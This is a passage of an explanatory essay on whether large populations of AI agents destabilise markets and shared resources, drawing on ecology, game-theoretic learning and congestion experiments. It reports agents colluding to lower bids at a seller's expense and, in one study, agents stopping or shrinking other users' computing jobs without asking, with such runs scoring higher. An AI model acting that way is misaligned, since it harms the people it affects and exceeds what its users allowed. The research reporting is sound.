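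S is harder to define for a society than for an ecosystem. In ecology it counts species, so doubling the rabbit population leaves S unchanged. A thousand shopping agents that run on the same model might count as a thousand parts or as one. If they react to a price independently and in random directions, their combined effect on a shop is about 32 times that of a single agent (√1,000 ≈ 32). If they all react identically, the effect is 1,000 times that of a single agent, so it makes more sense to treat them as one very strong part, and adding copies then raises σ rather than S.

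The economist Herbert Simon offered a way to draw the boundaries in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He concedes that the choice of elementary parts is somewhat arbitrary even in physics, but describes a class of systems in which some choices work better than others. One example is a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature evens out within each room in hours, but across the building it takes days. For the first few hours, each room behaves almost independently. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building, because each room responds only to the average temperature of its neighbours.

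Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Many organisations are nearly decomposable because people deal mostly with colleagues in their own department. Economies are too, because the price of a good depends mainly on the prices of a few others. A firm can therefore count as one part in a study of changes over months and as many parts in a study of changes over minutes. Before counting a group of AI agents as one part, researchers would need to check whether its members settle down among themselves much faster than they respond to outsiders.

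### Do modules protect a system?

Simon also thought that modules help complex systems form. In his parable, two watchmakers each build watches of 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever the telephone rings, because an unfinished watch falls apart. The other builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units. With a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Modules also limit the damage when a large system fails. Simon notes that after Alexander the Great died, his empire broke up into some of the major units from which it had grown.

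May gave a small example in which modules improved stability. A system of 12 parts with a connectance of 15% was almost never stable, but 35% of such systems were stable when the same number of links ran only within three separate blocks of four. Each part still has as many partners as before, so σ√(SC) is unchanged. The gain comes from chance, because small blocks vary more than large systems and about 70% of the blocks were stable. For large systems the benefit is less certain. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of the theory, reports that modules are only moderately stabilising, and only when they are of similar size and the average effect between parts is negative.

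Modules still slow the spread of a shock, which can settle within one group before it reaches the next. AI agents could take this advantage away. Simon observed that telephone wires allow strong links between distant points, so physical closeness matters less to the structure of a society. An agent can contact a supplier's warehouse, bank and insurer at once, without going through the departments that used to pass messages along. Sinha suggests that faster transactions may destabilise markets because new shocks arrive before each part of the market has recovered from the last one.

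### Why an economy might drift to the edge

Moran and Bouchaud (2019), in *May's Instability in Large Economies*, conjecture that growth and competition repeatedly push economies towards the edge of stability. In their model, firms buy inputs from one another and combine them in fixed proportions, just as a bakery cannot replace missing yeast with extra flour. In the simplest version, each firm needs J units from each of c suppliers and turns one set of these inputs into z units of its product. Other firms use Jc of every z units, so households get something only if z > Jc. With J = 1, four suppliers and z = 5, one unit in five reaches households. The condition contains no square root because each supplier adds to the inputs a firm needs and no effects cancel out.

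Ordinary business decisions can use up this margin. It disappears if production becomes more complicated and every firm needs a fifth input, or if firms aim for profits of 20% of sales, which lowers their effective productivity from 5 to 4. Firms that save money by relying on a single supplier lose the ability to substitute one input for another. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, shortages of a few seemingly minor components severely disrupted carmakers. In the model, even adding a firm that buys from existing firms and sells to them has the same effect as making those firms less productive and more dependent on inputs. Productivity can rise to compensate, but raising it is expensive, so Moran and Bouchaud expect it to stay close to the minimum that keeps the economy working. After a crisis, firms accept lower profits for a while, and then the economy drifts back toward that minimum.

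Near the edge of instability, a small local shock can start a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one triggers the next. In Bouchaud's explanation, each failure directly causes R further failures on average. The average cascade then contains 1/(1 − R) failures, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At R = 1 the average is infinite, although most cascades are still small. An economy with R near 1 can look healthy for years and then have a crisis with no obvious cause.

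Moran and Bouchaud simulated 1,500 firms with four suppliers each and found that the pattern of failures depended on how much the firms differed in productivity. When all were about equally productive, a shock that did any damage usually brought down most of the economy. When productivity varied widely, weak shocks ruined only a few fragile firms near their origin, while stronger ones set off chains of failures of every size.

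There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Moran and Bouchaud examined 10,447 real firms with 40,300 supply links, but they lacked data on the amounts traded and on each firm's productivity, so they could study the shape of the network but not how close it was to instability. Their model is also static, so firms cannot look for new suppliers when one fails, and a crisis appears only as a negative price. Bouchaud later warned that analogies between avalanches and economic crises may be misleading, and described a rival explanation in which a few very large firms cause the big swings.

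The model shows how AI agents could make an economy either more or less stable. An agent that finds a replacement supplier within minutes makes inputs easier to substitute, and in the simulations enough substitution made an unworkable economy viable again. But if principals tell their agents to cut every avoidable cost, the agents will cut spare stock and second suppliers. Bouchaud argues that efficiency and resilience often conflict, and that policymakers should treat resilience as a goal in its own right.

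### What would have to be measured

This mathematics supports the claim that new AI agents threaten a society's stability when they add links, or make links stronger, without a matching increase in the speed of correction or in effects that offset one another. It does not support the claim that a society becomes unstable once it contains a certain number of agents, and the number of agents alone is a poor guide to stability.

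Stability depends more on how many others each agent directly affects, and how unevenly those links are distributed, than on the total number of agents. Logs of payments and requests could show much of this. The strength of the effects is harder to measure, because two agents that change their prices together may both be responding to the same news. Researchers would have to change one agent's behaviour on purpose, perhaps in a test market, and record how much the others change theirs. Such experiments would also show whether the responses offset the change or reinforce it, and which agents react so similarly that they should be counted as one. They would also have to measure how quickly agents or their principals correct a mistake, compared with how quickly its effects spread.

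Theorists have begun to adapt the mathematics to AI. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) derives a limit on how tightly a group of AI models can be linked before the links alone make it unstable. The limit depends on the shape of the network and on how quickly each model corrects itself. It comes from a linear mathematical model that can be solved exactly, not from observations of real agents.

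Recovery times offer a cruder test that requires no map of the network. Systems close to instability recover slowly from small shocks, so a regulator could check whether prices, queues or error rates take longer to return to normal as agents become more common. Slow recovery could have other causes, however, and fast recovery would be reassuring only until agents change how they respond to one another, which agents that learn keep doing.

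## Whether agents that keep adapting to each other settle down

May's criterion treats the effect of one part on another as fixed, but agents that learn keep changing those effects. Suppose a seller's agent finds by trial and error that a price of €9 earns the most while a rival charges €10. The rival's agent loses customers, experiments and cuts its price to €8.50, so what the first agent learned is now out of date. Because each agent's best price depends on what the other charges, a method that reliably finds the best price when rivals' prices stay fixed may never settle on one when rivals are also adapting.

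### Why learning can go in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of agents that keep adapting without settling down. Ann always plays rock, so Bob learns to play paper. Ann then switches to scissors, Bob to rock, Ann to paper, Bob to scissors and Ann back to rock, and the cycle repeats. The game's only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. Learners that always play whatever looks best cannot stay there. If Ann drifts to playing rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, Bob does slightly better with paper and plays only that, which gives Ann a reason to play only scissors.

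Cycling isn't always harmful. Ann and Bob take turns winning, and on average they earn exactly what they would at the equilibrium. Cycling does more damage when other people have to plan around the players' moves, as customers and suppliers must when prices keep changing.

Agents that explore more are less likely to get caught in such a cycle. In Q-learning, a common model, an agent scores each action by a running average of what it has earned, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T). The exploration rate T governs how often the agent tries actions other than the one that currently looks best. If two actions score 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 99.995% of the time at T = 0.1. At a high T, Bob would respond to Ann's 34% with only a little more paper, and the cycle would fade. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the cycle fades at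 any T above zero if both players learn in small steps.

### What happens in randomly generated games

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated games at random to find out how common such behaviour is. They call a game complicated if it offers many possible moves. Noughts and crosses has 765 positions, and children soon learn to force a draw, whereas chess has about 10⁴⁷ and nobody knows how to play it perfectly. In the random games, two players had 50 moves each, which makes 2,500 combinations. For every combination, Galla and Farmer drew each player's payoff from a bell curve, then kept the payoffs fixed while the players learned. The game was random, but the result of each round depended only on the players' moves. This let them study typical members of the set of all possible games, much as May studied typical ecosystems.

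The outcome depended on how far the players' interests conflicted and how long they remembered past payoffs. Galla and Farmer measured conflict by the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, to 0, where the payoffs are unrelated. Their players added up past payoffs, so a long memory turned a small advantage into a strong preference, which had the same effect as a low T. Learning tended to settle when T was high and the correlation was close to −1. When T was low and the payoffs were unrelated, play usually ended in a cycle or in chaos, where play never repeats and a tiny difference at the start leads to very different play later.

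In the chaotic games, a player could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² of choosing a move for a long time, then suddenly favour it. The players' total earnings went through calm and turbulent periods, as share prices do. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable, because play becomes so irregular that no method could predict it from a realistic amount of past data. They note that people's learning settings in laboratory experiments seem to fall in or near the chaotic range, though those experiments used games with few moves.

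Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players, with each player's payoff depending on what all the others do. When payoffs are unrelated, learning settles only if

T > √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. In the model's units, T must exceed 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 52 for a thousand. Conversely, at T = 10 learning stops settling once there are more than 37 players. The region of stable learning thus shrinks towards nothing as players are added. The square root recalls May's criterion, with every part linked to every other.

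The kind of instability depends on the players' interests. Players who compete end up in cycles or chaos, while players whose interests mostly agree settle into one of several outcomes, depending on where they start.

The formula is an approximation for games in which each player has very many moves to choose from, but Sanders and colleagues could check it only in small games. A game with ten players and ten moves each would need 100 billion random payoffs. In their five-player simulations, each player had only four moves, and the formula matched the results only roughly.

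### Why real games may be kinder

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, link the failure to settle to loops like the one that traps Ann and Bob. They worked out each player's best reply to every move by the opponent, then checked whether following these replies led back to the starting point. When two players have ten possible moves each and their payoffs have a correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of random games contain such a loop. In 1,000 random games with 20 moves, the prevalence of loops predicted fairly well how often six learning rules failed to settle. One of these rules has players anticipate the opponent's next move, so the problem isn't limited to agents that react only to past moves.

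However, people designed the rules of auctions, stock exchanges and road traffic, and may have done so, knowingly or not, in ways that let participants learn to play them. Pangallo and colleagues compare this possibility with ecology, where researchers have spent decades working out why real ecosystems persist despite May's result. But real markets and elections are less obviously stable than ecosystems. Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether real games are easier to learn than random ones.

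Some classes of games have no loops. In potential games, a single number rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits that player. The driving game is a potential game, where the number is the count of pairs of drivers who keep to the same side. Suppose five of ten drivers keep left and five keep right, which makes 20 matching pairs. A driver on the left meets four others who keep left and five who keep right, so switching benefits that driver and raises the count to 21. Every later switch that benefits the driver making it raises the count again. Since ten drivers form only 45 pairs, the switching must stop, and here it stops after five switches, with everybody on the same side. Dominance-solvable games, in which players can rule out bad moves one after another until each player has one left, also have no loops.

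The argument about the drivers depends on their switching one at a time. If all ten switch at once, five still keep left and five keep right, and all ten have the same reason to switch again. Agents that react to the same signal on the same schedule could therefore keep switching without ever settling, even in a game that is easy to learn.

Outside potential games, the order of moves can matter even when players take turns. In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) studied players who each make the best reply to the others' current moves. In large random games with a fixed order of turns, play almost never reached an equilibrium in which each player keeps to one move. About 63% of these games have such an equilibrium, and when one existed, play with a random order nearly always reached it. A marketplace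 that let agents act only at random moments might therefore settle more often, although play with a random order also took longer to settle.

### How many others each agent deals with

In the model of Sanders and colleagues, every player affects every other. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, placed the agents in a network instead. Each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours, using the same mix of moves against all of them, and adds up the payoffs. Hussain and colleagues proved that Q-learning settles at a single resting point, whatever the start, if every agent has

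T > ½ × σ × n.

Here n is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and σ measures how closely the payoffs of two neighbours align. σ is zero when one neighbour's gain is always the other's loss, and largest when both always earn the same.

The number of agents doesn't appear in the condition. Suppose σ is 1. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so any T above 1 is enough, whether the ring contains ten agents or a billion. In a fully connected group of 1,000, each agent has 999 neighbours, and T must exceed 499.5.

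Meeting this condition guarantees that learning settles, but a group that fails to meet it may settle anyway, so the figure of 499.5 doesn't show that 1,000 connected agents would be unstable at lower values of T. Simulations of two games related to rock-paper-scissors did follow the same pattern as the condition, however. The lowest T at which learning settled didn't change as rings grew, but it rose in proportion to the number of agents in fully connected groups.

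Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, obtained similar results for random networks of up to 200 agents, where the average number of neighbours matters most. In one game, more than 150 agents could settle with an exploration rate T below 2 when each pair had a 5% chance of being linked, but as few as 25 could fail to settle when the chance was 75%. In networks made up of several communities, the sparsely linked communities settled at lower exploration rates than the dense ones.

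An agent that explores keeps taking actions it has reason to think inferior, so the group settles at only an approximate equilibrium, where agents could still gain something by changing strategy alone. Hussain and colleagues show that an agent's possible gain equals T times a number that depends on its mix of actions. This number is zero for an agent that chooses all its actions equally often, so exploring agents have nothing to gain by changing alone in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose equally often.

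In the driving game, the theorem guarantees stability only when T is too high for drivers to settle on a side. Two drivers who meet always earn the same, which makes σ equal to 2, so drivers who each meet n others satisfy the condition once T exceeds n. But a direct calculation shows that once T exceeds n/2, the only resting point is one where everybody picks a side at random. The population is then stable, but half of all meetings end with neither driver getting through. At lower values of T, the drivers can settle on the left or on the right. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it guarantees a single resting point, and a useful convention needs at least two possible ones.

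Hussain and colleagues suggest having a coordinator start with high exploration rates and repeatedly lower the rate of whichever agent could gain most by changing its strategy, until play no longer settles. In 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, this tended to bring play closer to an exact equilibrium. The coordinator has to control every agent's settings, which may be feasible inside one company but not in an open market.

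Leonte and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no learning rule in which players ignore one another's payoffs leads to equilibrium in every game.

### What this means for AI agents

Principals generally want their agents to take the best available action, and few will want them to experiment when this mainly helps everyone else's agents to settle. Competition is therefore likely to push exploration rates down. An agent that can contact anyone may also have far more neighbours than a person does. Less exploration and more neighbours both take a population further from the conditions under which the theorem guarantees that learning settles. In the model, though, an agent that could contact a million sellers but regularly trades with only three has three neighbours.

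Most current AI agents run on language models, which usually adapt during a task by reading a record of earlier events rather than by updating scores. The formulas for Q-learning therefore don't apply to them directly, but low exploration may still be a problem. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), language models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. Aligned models, which are further trained to behave as users want, did worse than models without that training. The paper examines how deterministic their moves were as a possible explanation.

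*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that agents which learn to predict the others from past play, and respond almost optimally, eventually come close to an equilibrium in games that repeat forever, even if they look only one round ahead. The proof covers long-run outcomes, so it is less reassuring about a market where new agents arrive every day.

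In experiments, whether agents settle down depends heavily on their instructions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the equilibrium. When told to maximise profit over a stated number of rounds, they changed their bids very slowly. When the instructions left out the number of rounds, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and behaviour became unstable. Principals often leave out this number because they rarely know how many times their agent will meet the same competitors.

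Yao and colleagues also told two agents that both would profit from lower bids. The agents then settled into what a seller would call collusion. Their bids fell from the equilibrium level of 0.5 towards 0.1, which would raise each agent's profit from 0.5 to 0.9 at the seller's expense. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found similar variety in pricing. Standard learning algorithms converged to the equilibrium price, while agents built on the same language model could keep prices high, stay near the equilibrium or undercut their rivals, depending on their setup and their opponents.

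The format of an agent's records also affects stability. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, 2025) had 18 agents choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. Agents that received a summary of earlier rounds came closer to equilibrium than agents that received the full transcript. Play was also steadier when agents learned how much better they could have done, instead of only what they had earned, and when they saw only their own past choices. An operator could therefore make a population more or less stable by changing how its software reports results, without changing the model.

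Other route-choice experiments show that a population can settle as a whole while its members keep moving. The members did stop in *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), where all 40 agents took the road that looked faster on the first day, some then moved to the other, and all stayed where they were once travel times were equal. But *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes a study in which travellers choosing between two identical roads kept switching long after the start. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation of 16 travellers based on a language model's choices. Their average travel time came within 5% of the equilibrium while individuals kept switching, and the gap shrank as the number of travellers grew. Such a population is settled enough for a road planner who cares only about total traffic,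 but not for a supplier that has built a machine for one particular customer, because its income depends on that customer staying.

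## What happens when many agents compete for limited capacity

Even steady traffic causes delays when it exceeds what the road can carry. Congestion is the loss that arises when more agents demand a resource than it can serve, whether the resource is a road, a server or an official's working day. Drivers in the driving game did best by choosing the same side as everyone else, but agents competing for limited capacity do best by choosing what the others avoid. This is hard for agents that reason alike, because they tend to make the same choice.

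### Why identical forecasts fail

W. Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) describes the standard example. Every Thursday, 100 people decide separately whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only with 60 guests or fewer. If they all forecast attendance by the same method, they prove it wrong, because everyone goes when the forecast is 40 and nobody goes when it is 80. Arthur therefore supposed that people hold many different forecasting rules and rely on whichever has worked best lately. Attendance then fluctuates around 60. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), he explains that if 70% of the rules forecast more than 60 for a while, only about 30 people will come, which discredits those rules and favours the ones that forecast about 30.

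In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that the hard question is whether players can reduce fluctuations in attendance around the limit.

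Those fluctuations matter because overload can be frequent even when average demand is well below capacity. Suppose each of the 100 people goes to the bar with probability 1/2, so that 50 come on average. If they decide independently, attendance typically differs from 50 by about 5, and the bar is overcrowded on only 2% of evenings. If they all follow the same coin toss, the average is still 50, but the bar is overcrowded on half of all evenings. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of demand for cases in between as

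Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where N is the number of agents, p the probability that each makes a request, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' choices. With N = 100 and p = 1/2, a correlation of just 0.05 raises the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, from 5 to 12.

The effect reverses when average demand exceeds capacity. Suppose each person goes with probability 0.7. The bar is then overcrowded on 98% of evenings if people decide independently, but on only 70% if they all follow a single shared decision, because everybody stays at home on the other 30%.

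### Do more sophisticated agents cause more overload?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly choose whether to request a resource that could serve C of them, with C ranging from 1 to 6. The agents ran on six small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters, with two agents sharing one model. Each round, each agent's model predicted the number of requests from those in recent rounds, and the experimenter's program converted this prediction into a probability that demand would fit within C. Agents called followers tended to request the resource when the forecast was favourable, and anti-followers tended to do the opposite. An agent won the round if it requested and demand was within C, or if it held back and demand exceeded C.

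Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Each agent requests with probability C/N.
2. Agents run identical models and learn how far to follow their forecasts.
3. Agents run different models and always follow their forecasts.
4. Agents run different models and learn how far to follow them.
5. Agents do the same as at level 4, and also form groups with others of similar disposition.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels and simulated the rest, using 20 random seeds of 500 rounds each. Level 1 overloaded the resource least when C/N was below about 0.5, while levels 4 and 5 did best above that, with almost no overload. At C = 1, level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, though its followers won 84.2% of the time. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, but with five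 stations it should invest in diverse models that learn.

The comparison favours level 1, however, because requesting with probability C/N requires knowing both numbers, and the other agents never learn either. Even so, level 1 overloads often. With seven agents and C = 2, the probability of at most two requests is

(5/7)⁷ + 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ + 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.68,

so it overloads in about 32% of rounds.

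Johnson's setup also explains much of the more sophisticated agents' failure. He spaced their initial dispositions evenly between follower and anti-follower. If all the models give a probability x that demand will fit, a full follower requests with probability x and a full anti-follower with probability 1 − x. The average request probability across the group is therefore 1/2, whatever the capacity, so about 3.5 of the seven agents would make a request each round. Johnson reports three to four at level 5. Seven coin flips would produce the same average, which makes them a useful baseline.

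| Capacity C | C/N | Overload if each agent requests with probability C/N | Overload if each agent tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

Coin flips thus reproduce both the crossover near 0.5 and the overload of more than 90% at C = 1. The experiment is good evidence that agents will overload a scarce resource if their demand doesn't adjust to capacity, but weak evidence that intelligence causes the overload.

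If the resource is overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, an agent that never requested it would win 91.5% of the time, more than the followers' 84.2%. At C = 1, the resource can serve only one agent in each of the remaining rounds, so nearly all the followers' wins came from not requesting it.

Forming groups had opposite effects on either side of the crossover. In a version with 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson attributes the improvement to groups limiting how many agents can move together. But both results would also follow if grouping simply made requests more correlated, since correlation reduces overload when average demand exceeds capacity and increases it otherwise. Johnson also imposed the grouping mechanism, so the experiment can't show whether agents would form such groups themselves. He defends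 the tiny models as realistic for devices that must work without a reliable internet connection.

Mori and Johnson used much larger models and told the agents both N and C. In groups of four with capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent decided by coin flip, the rate would be 31%, but that baseline ignores the agents' incentive to make requests. If all four used the same equilibrium strategy under the study's scoring rule, each would make a request 65% of the time, and the resource would be overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as four self-interested players at equilibrium.

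The evidence for the gap between larger and smaller models is weaker. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other conditions also varied between the runs, including the personalities assigned in the agents' instructions. In groups of three with capacity for one, overload ranged from 25% when all the agents were cautious to 89% when all were optimistic. The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other data. Since an overload takes at least three of the four agents, the agents must on average have contributed to one in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents in the larger-model runs with N = 4 in a category whose members averaged only 21%.

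### When agents receive the same information

Experiments from late 2026 separate ability from similarity more clearly. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents play the minority game, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Flash-Lite. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, a single agent with the stronger model earned 0.11 more per round than the others. With two or three such agents the advantage was gone, and with six they earned 0.33 less than the weaker ones. The pilot had only one to three runs per setting, but six of 11 agents are a majority, so the stronger agents necessarily lose whenever they all choose the same side. A model that gives one firm an advantage can therefore put it at a disadvantage once its competitors adopt the same model.

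Public information can lead similar agents to make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose every day between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an equal split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Without a traffic report, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the previous day's less crowded road cut the average to 64 minutes. When the tip also warned that many drivers were expected to follow it, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to switch. Their trips averaged 95 minutes, although any one of them could have saved more than an hour by switching alone.

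The size of the effect depended on the model. In two other model families, the warning added only 3 to 5 minutes. When the original model reasoned before answering, trips with the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

People coped much better. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split, with trips of about 62 minutes. Some regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, so their habits largely offset one another. In groups of 15 agents and five people, most of the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80. If the same happened outside the laboratory, the agents' principals would bear the delays from congestion, and people who decided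 for themselves would gain.

Accurate evidence of restored capacity can also cause crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the same three researchers gave nine agents one last chance each to submit a job to either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. The agents had correct evidence that A was working again after a failure. With four of the five models, nearly all the agents chose A, so six jobs went through and B went unused. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, about 7.4 jobs would have gone through on average.

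Showing two of the models that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average to 7.25 jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine Sol agents saw the same number, they completed only 5.1 jobs, because whole groups sometimes moved to the smaller server together. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and spread its requests only under an explicit rule. Crowding did no harm when A had room for everyone, or when the agents could try again in another round.

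### One agent for each person or one for everybody

A coordinator that sees all the requests could avoid such crowding by assigning each job a place. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured what a group loses without such a coordinator. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served all the users, testing five models in 77 scenarios.

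In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, which varied in importance. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Many of the separate agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, so a high-scoring run can include conduct that the affected users would resent.

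The other settings were a queue for merging software changes, a clinic with a full calendar, and personal assistants that arranged group orders. The coordinator also did better than separate agents in these settings, though by a smaller margin in the software queue. There, with Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 92% of the best result and separate agents achieved 81%. Communication didn't always help separate agents, and in the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message one another successfully booked fewer urgent patients than those that shared only the calendar and patient notes.

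Paliskara and colleagues repaired much of the damage, but each setting needed a different remedy. Adding a coordinator, an agent that directed the others, helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised success with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with a coordinator. Blocking the personal assistants from placing orders until they had read their messages also helped. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with this block and 46% without it.

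These remedies need someone with authority over the shared system, as there is in a laboratory or clinic but not on the open internet. A coordinator also has to decide whose job waits, and the person who waits has no agent to argue for them. The experiment measured results for the group, so it doesn't show whether each user would prefer this arrangement.

### When requests no longer take effort

Many institutions never needed a formal limit on requests because writing a request took enough work to keep the numbers down. Suppose a grant is worth €100,000 to an applicant, and an application takes two weeks of work worth €2,000. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 2%. If an agent can write the application for €10, that threshold falls to one in 10,000. The same fall in transaction costs that makes small bargains worthwhile therefore also encourages applications that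 are unlikely to succeed, and a person still has to spend time judging each one.

Two institutions ran into this problem in 2025. The US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, found that some researchers had submitted more than 40 applications each in a single round, most of them apparently written at least partly by AI. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six a year from each researcher. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data, reported in July 2025 that about a fifth of the year's security reports were worthless AI output and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026.

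Better AI agents would write fewer worthless reports, but genuine reports also take time to check. An institution can have its own agents do the first reading. Applicants' agents will then learn what the institution's agents favour, and people who write their own applications may be at a disadvantage.

### Prices, queues and quotas

Congestion pricing charges users for the delay they impose on others. Suppose one road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, and another always takes 60 minutes. Without a toll, half the drivers take the first road, and every trip takes 60 minutes. If only a quarter took it, their trips would take 40 minutes, and the average for all drivers would fall to 55. A toll worth 20 minutes of a driver's time produces this split. But the drivers who pay it are no better off, since 40 minutes plus the toll equals the 60 minutes they spent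 before. The toll collector receives the whole gain, so the public benefits only if the collector spends the money on the public.

When incomes differ, the fast road is used mainly by drivers who can easily afford the toll. In this example, the others still need 60 minutes. They would be worse off if the second road also slowed down as more drivers moved to it.

Pricing suits AI agents in some ways, because they can keep comparing a changing price with the value of a request, and a principal who starts a thousand copies pays a thousand times. But what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need, so pricing is a poor way to ration court hearings or comments on a proposed law. A deposit that the office returns for every serious request is milder, but it still shuts out people who can't spare the money, and honest people lose it when a reviewer misjudges their requests.

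Queues look fairer because everyone has to spend time waiting. A long wait also discourages people who don't much want what is on offer. Waiting through an agent takes almost none of the principal's time, so this deterrent disappears and the queue grows. If places go to whoever asks first, agents will take them within seconds, and people without agents will lose out. Drawing lots among all requests made on the same day removes the advantage of speed, but it rewards principals who submit many requests.

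A quota limits each person to a fixed number of requests, whatever their wealth or speed. It disadvantages people with a good reason to ask often, such as a scientist who leads many projects or a patient with several illnesses. If the office sets the quota too high, demand will still exceed capacity, and if it sets it too low, reviewers will sit idle while people with urgent requests wait for the next period. The office must also know which requests come from the same principal, so a quota may exclude people who can't easily prove who they are.

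## How shared models and dense links spread failures

Quotas and prices can keep agents from overloading an office, but the requests that get through may still all contain the same mistake. Agents with the same underlying model may make the same mistakes even if they never communicate, so cutting the links between them doesn't correct a mistake they already share. Failures can also spread from one agent to others that depend on it, even if they run different software. For example, a wide choice of models doesn't help a firm whose only supplier has stopped delivering.

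### Why a million agents can be worth ten

Suppose 100 people guess the weight of an ox, and each typically misses by 50 kg. If their errors are independent, most cancel out and the average guess misses by only about 5 kg. If everyone has the same misleading view of the ox, the errors don't cancel. Let ρ be the correlation between any two guessers' errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The average of n guesses is then as accurate as the average of

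n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of independent agents. Its denominator is the factor by which correlation raised the variance of demand in Mori and Johnson's formula.

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2, and a million to just under ten. A million guessers with this correlation would still miss the ox's weight by about 16 kg.

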